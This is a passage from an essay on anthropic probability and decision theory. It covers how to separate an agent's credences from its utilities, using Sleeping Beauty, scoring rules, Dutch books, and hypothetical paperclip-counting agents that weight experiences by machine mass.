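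Decision theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that a given result has the same utility in every state. Only the middle row then fits. But someone has to decide what counts as the same result, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane pointed out in 1990 with a currency example. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen, and a trader is indifferent between getting a dollar if the first rate holds and getting a dollar if the second does. If a dollar has constant value to her, she considers the two rates equally likely. But she is also indifferent between getting 100 yen at the first rate and 200 yen at the second. If a yen has constant value to her, she must think the first rate is twice as likely as the second.

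Like the two currencies, existing paperclips and mass-weighted experiences have an exchange rate, which depends on the machine. An object-counting agent by definition values a paperclip equally in every state, so when it picks A we can infer that its credence in the light machine is above 4/9. Manfred's conclusion about the paperclip maximizer was therefore sound. The same inference fails for an experience-counting agent, because it is unclear whether seeing a paperclip on a 2 kg machine is the same result as seeing one on a 1 kg machine.

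### What else we could ask the agent

The economist Edi Karni helped develop a method for separating probability from utility by asking for hypothetical preferences as well as real ones. We ask the agent what it would choose if each machine had a probability of ½. If it still gives the heavy machine double weight, the factor of 2 must be in its utility. But an agent that weights minds by mass may distinguish the coin's chance from a mind's credence about where it is. Even when told that the coin is fair, it may adopt a credence of ⅔ in the heavy machine. For the test to work, the agent has to accept a stated credence about its own location, which it may regard as irrational.

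We could also let the agent choose its machine. Suppose it is on the 1 kg machine and will see 4 paperclips, but can give up one of them to run on the 2 kg machine instead. The agent in the top row of the table compares 4 × 1 = 4 with 3 × 2 = 6 and switches. The agent in the middle row values paperclips equally on both machines, so it stays and keeps all 4. The agent in the bottom row compares 4 × 0.625 = 2.5 with 3 × 5 = 15 and would give up much more than one paperclip to switch. We can work out the ratio of each agent's utilities from the most it will give up, and then its probabilities from its bets.

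This works because the agent's choice changes the state, whereas the identity above covers only bets on states the agent can't affect. People can also use the method to examine their own views. Those who think mass matters but wouldn't give up anything to run on a thicker computer have put the weight in their probabilities. The method doesn't help with yttrium's colored lights or Beauty's coin, where the agent can't choose which situation it is in.

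### Scoring credences for accuracy

In *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena*, Manfred concedes that betting isn't always a valid guide to probability. It works in Sleeping Beauty only because the payouts are simple, and Manfred says it would be safer to derive the probabilities from the agent's information. One might hope to avoid payoffs altogether by asking which credences are most accurate.

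Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, try this with the Brier score. The score is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Squaring makes the score proper, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by announcing their actual credence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of rain. With the plain difference, announcing 80% would have an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and announcing 100% would have a better one, 0.2. With squares, the expected score is 0.16 for announcing 80% and 0.2 for announcing 100%.

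Now let h be Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes. Her inaccuracy is (1 − h)² after heads and h² at each of the two awakenings after tails. We can add up the inaccuracy of her awakenings or average it:

Expected total: ½ × (1 − h)² + ½ × 2h²

Expected average: ½ × (1 − h)² + ½ × h²

The expected total inaccuracy is lowest when h is 1/3, and the expected average is lowest when h is 1/2. The expected total is 1/3 for a thirder and 3/8 for a halfer, while the expected average is 5/18 for a thirder and 1/4 for a halfer. *Sleeping Beauty an accuracy based approach* extends the result to every strictly proper score, meaning any score for which only the honest credence does best, so switching to another such score won't settle the dispute.

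We can't use accuracy to settle whether to weight by mass, because we have to decide how much each machine's mistakes matter before we can calculate the best credence. If mistakes in state s count with weight w(s), the best credence in s is proportional to p(s) × w(s). When a fair coin flip determines whether you are on the 1 kg or the 2 kg machine, the best credence in being on the heavy one is ⅔ if its mistakes count double and ½ if both machines' mistakes count equally.

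Kierland and Monton consider both answers permissible for Beauty. Someone who adds up inaccuracy across awakenings can say that she should care about being wrong each time she is awake. Someone who averages it can say that she should care only about her present opinion and, since she doesn't know which awakening this is, should use the average as her best guess of its inaccuracy. But the average formula gives tails a weight of ½, which is what the halfer was trying to establish. A thirder who cares only about her present opinion would calculate ⅓ × (1 − h)² + ⅔ × h², where h is Beauty's credence in heads, and this is lowest when h is ⅓. The same aim therefore supports either answer, depending on the probability already assigned to tails.

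They are less permissive about duplicates. Suppose God tosses the coin and, after tails, creates an exact duplicate of Beauty on an exact duplicate of Earth. They argue that her credence in heads should stay at ½, because getting her own beliefs right doesn't include getting other people's right. They also point out that the reasoning that leads to ⅓ would reduce her credence in heads to about 1/1000 if there were 999 duplicates. By the same reasoning, anyone who gave even a tiny credence to the hypothesis that the world splits into a billion copies every second would soon be almost certain of it.

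The distinction between awakenings and duplicates is hard to apply to a computer program. We could run the program, restore it to its saved state and run it again on the same computer, which resembles a second awakening. Or we could do the second run on another computer, which resembles a duplicate. It would be odd if the program's credence in heads depended on which computer we used when nothing else about its situation had changed.

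In another of Kierland and Monton's examples, Beauty and any duplicate will each suffer pain equal to the inaccuracy of their credence. A utilitarian Beauty, choosing on Sunday what to believe on Monday, has an ethical reason to choose ⅓, because that minimizes expected total pain. Kierland and Monton don't find this troubling, since ethical and epistemic goals can conflict. But it means an observer who knew Beauty's credence was ⅓ couldn't tell whether it reflected her evidence or her concern for the duplicate.

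*Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom* disputes the idea that averaging favors halfers. It argues that the halfer's credence is dominated in average accuracy, while the thirder's is not. One credence usually dominates another if it does better however things turn out. No credence could dominate ½ in that sense, because ½ has the lowest expected average inaccuracy. The argument must therefore depend on a different standard of comparison, which halfers would first have to accept.

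### Using the weight twice

Although choices don't show where the weight is, they can go wrong if it is in two places. Suppose Beauty can again buy tickets that pay 1 on tails, and wants to maximize her total winnings. If she is a thirder and also counts both of the tickets she would buy after tails, she values buying at price x at

⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × 2(1 − x) = 4/3 − 5x/3

This is positive for any price below ⅘. The extra awakening doubles the odds of tails twice, first in her credence, from 1:1 to 2:1, and then in her payoff, to 4:1.

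| Credence in tails | Tickets she counts after tails | Highest price | Times the extra awakening counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | One | ½ | 0 |
| ½ | Both | ⅔ | 1 |
| ⅔ | One | ⅔ | 1 |
| ⅔ | Both | ⅘ | 2 |

Only a top price of ⅔ maximizes her expected total. If she pays 0.75 per ticket, she loses 0.75 after heads and gains 0.5 after tails, an expected loss of about 125 over 1,000 runs. Paying 0.75 can also guarantee a loss. On Sunday, Beauty bets 0.6 on heads at even odds, which she considers fair. She then buys a ticket for 0.75 every time she wakes. After heads she wins 0.6 and loses 0.75, and after tails she loses 0.6 and wins 0.5, so she loses money either way.

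More awakenings increase the error in the odds. With n awakenings after tails, the right price is n/(n + 1), but a Beauty who counts the awakenings twice will pay up to n²/(n² + 1). For ten awakenings, these prices are about 91 and 99 cents. At 99 cents, she would lose 99 cents after heads and gain a total of 10 cents after tails.

A price of ⅔ fits two rows of the table, so Armstrong says that neither Beauty's credence nor her decision theory can be deduced from her actions alone. He adds that how much responsibility she takes for a joint decision also matters. If a thirder considers both tickets but credits herself with only half of their combined result, the ½ cancels the factor of 2 from counting both tickets. The expected value becomes ⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × ½ × 2(1 − x), and her highest price falls back to ⅔.

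Being halfers may not protect evidential decision theorists, who count both tickets, from a guaranteed loss, though all this might seem a reason for them to be halfers. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs a set of bets, in a variant of the puzzle, that guarantees them a loss whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument assumes that a choice is evidence about what the agent will do both when it has exactly the same information and when it has different but "symmetric" information. An evidential decision theorist could reject that assumption, but would then need to explain why choosing is evidence in one case and not the other.

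Armstrong draws the more radical conclusion that ordinary probability is the wrong tool for these cases. His reason is that Dutch books, which are among the strongest reasons for thinking that an agent needs probabilities, don't settle whether halfers or thirders are right here. His own theory uses the coin's chance of ½ and counts the linked purchases, so the extra awakening affects the calculation only through the number of purchases. He notes that one can also state the theory using various other probability assignments, and infers that none of them is fundamental.

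The same mistake is possible with mass. Suppose both machines are running, as in yttrium's version, but B gives 2 paperclips instead of 4. Weighted once by mass, A is worth 5 × 1 = 5 and B is worth 2 × 2 = 4, so the experience-counting agent picks A. If it also adopts credences of ⅓ and ⅔ because of the machines' masses, A is worth ⅓ × 1 × 5 and B is worth ⅔ × 2 × 2, a ratio of 5 to 8, so it picks B. Manfred's mass-squared robot would also pick B. An observer couldn't tell a robot that cares about mass squared from one that cares about mass but mistakenly counts it twice.

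Yttrium's reason for weighting by mass is that slicing a machine should not change the total. By that standard, using mass twice is a mistake. If the heavy machine is cut into two 1 kg machines that each see the same 2 paperclips, using mass once gives a total of 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4, the same as before the cut. Using mass twice makes the total fall from 4 × 2 = 8 to 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4.

Believers in many worlds could make a similar mistake. In Mallah's formula, $100 in a branch of weight ¼ contributes $25. Someone who multiplied by the weight once as an amount of consciousness and again as a probability would get $6.25.

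### Choices that distinguish the agents

We can learn more about an agent from several choices than from one. In the table, the experience-counting agents add up experiences across copies and use the zero rule unless otherwise indicated in the heading. All the agents trust the stated probabilities and make no further paperclips.

S, R and R′ are the options from the earlier example. S gives 6 paperclips for certain. R and R′ each give the agent a 0.4 chance of surviving to see 10. If the agent dies, 20 unseen paperclips appear under R and none under R′. The last row is the coin toss that leaves one copy after heads and two after tails. The two copies would both see the same 4 paperclips.

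| Choice | Counts objects | Counts what it seems to see | Counts real objects that it sees | Counts what it seems to see, survival-conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in a sealed vault, or 3 on a desk | Vault | Desk | Desk | Desk |
| 3 on a desk, or 20 simulated in a headset | Desk | Headset | Desk | Headset |
| S or R | R | S | S | R |
| S or R′ | S | S | S | R′ |
| 5 after heads, or 4 after tails | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

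Each column has a different pattern of answers, but other agents could produce some of the same patterns. In the last row, an agent that averages over copies compares 5 with 4 and chooses like the object-counting agent. If the averager also has a credence of ⅔ in tails, it compares ⅓ × 5 with ⅔ × 4 and takes the 4, like an agent that adds. This is the identity between probability and utility again, and further bets on the same coin wouldn't distinguish these last two agents.

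An agent's doubts about the set-up can also affect its answers. Suppose an object-counting agent has credence c that the machine really will make the 20 paperclips. It values R at 4 + 12c, so it picks S if c is below 1/6, and we might wrongly conclude that it cares only about what it sees.

An agent might take R′ because it gives being dead a fixed value of, say, 5 paperclips, rather than because it ignores its death. R′ is then worth 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. We can tell which by reducing the chance of survival to 1%. For an agent that values being dead at 5 paperclips, R′ is now worth 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.05, so it goes back to S. An agent that follows the survival-conditional rule still values R′ at 10.

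The table doesn't distinguish agents that weight experience by mass, because the machines could all weigh the same. Suppose an agent could have 3 paperclips on a 1 kg machine or 1 on a 2 kg machine. An agent that uses mass once would choose the 3 paperclips, and an agent that uses it twice would choose the 1. We would still have to ask the second agent whether it used mass twice on purpose, because its choice wouldn't show that.
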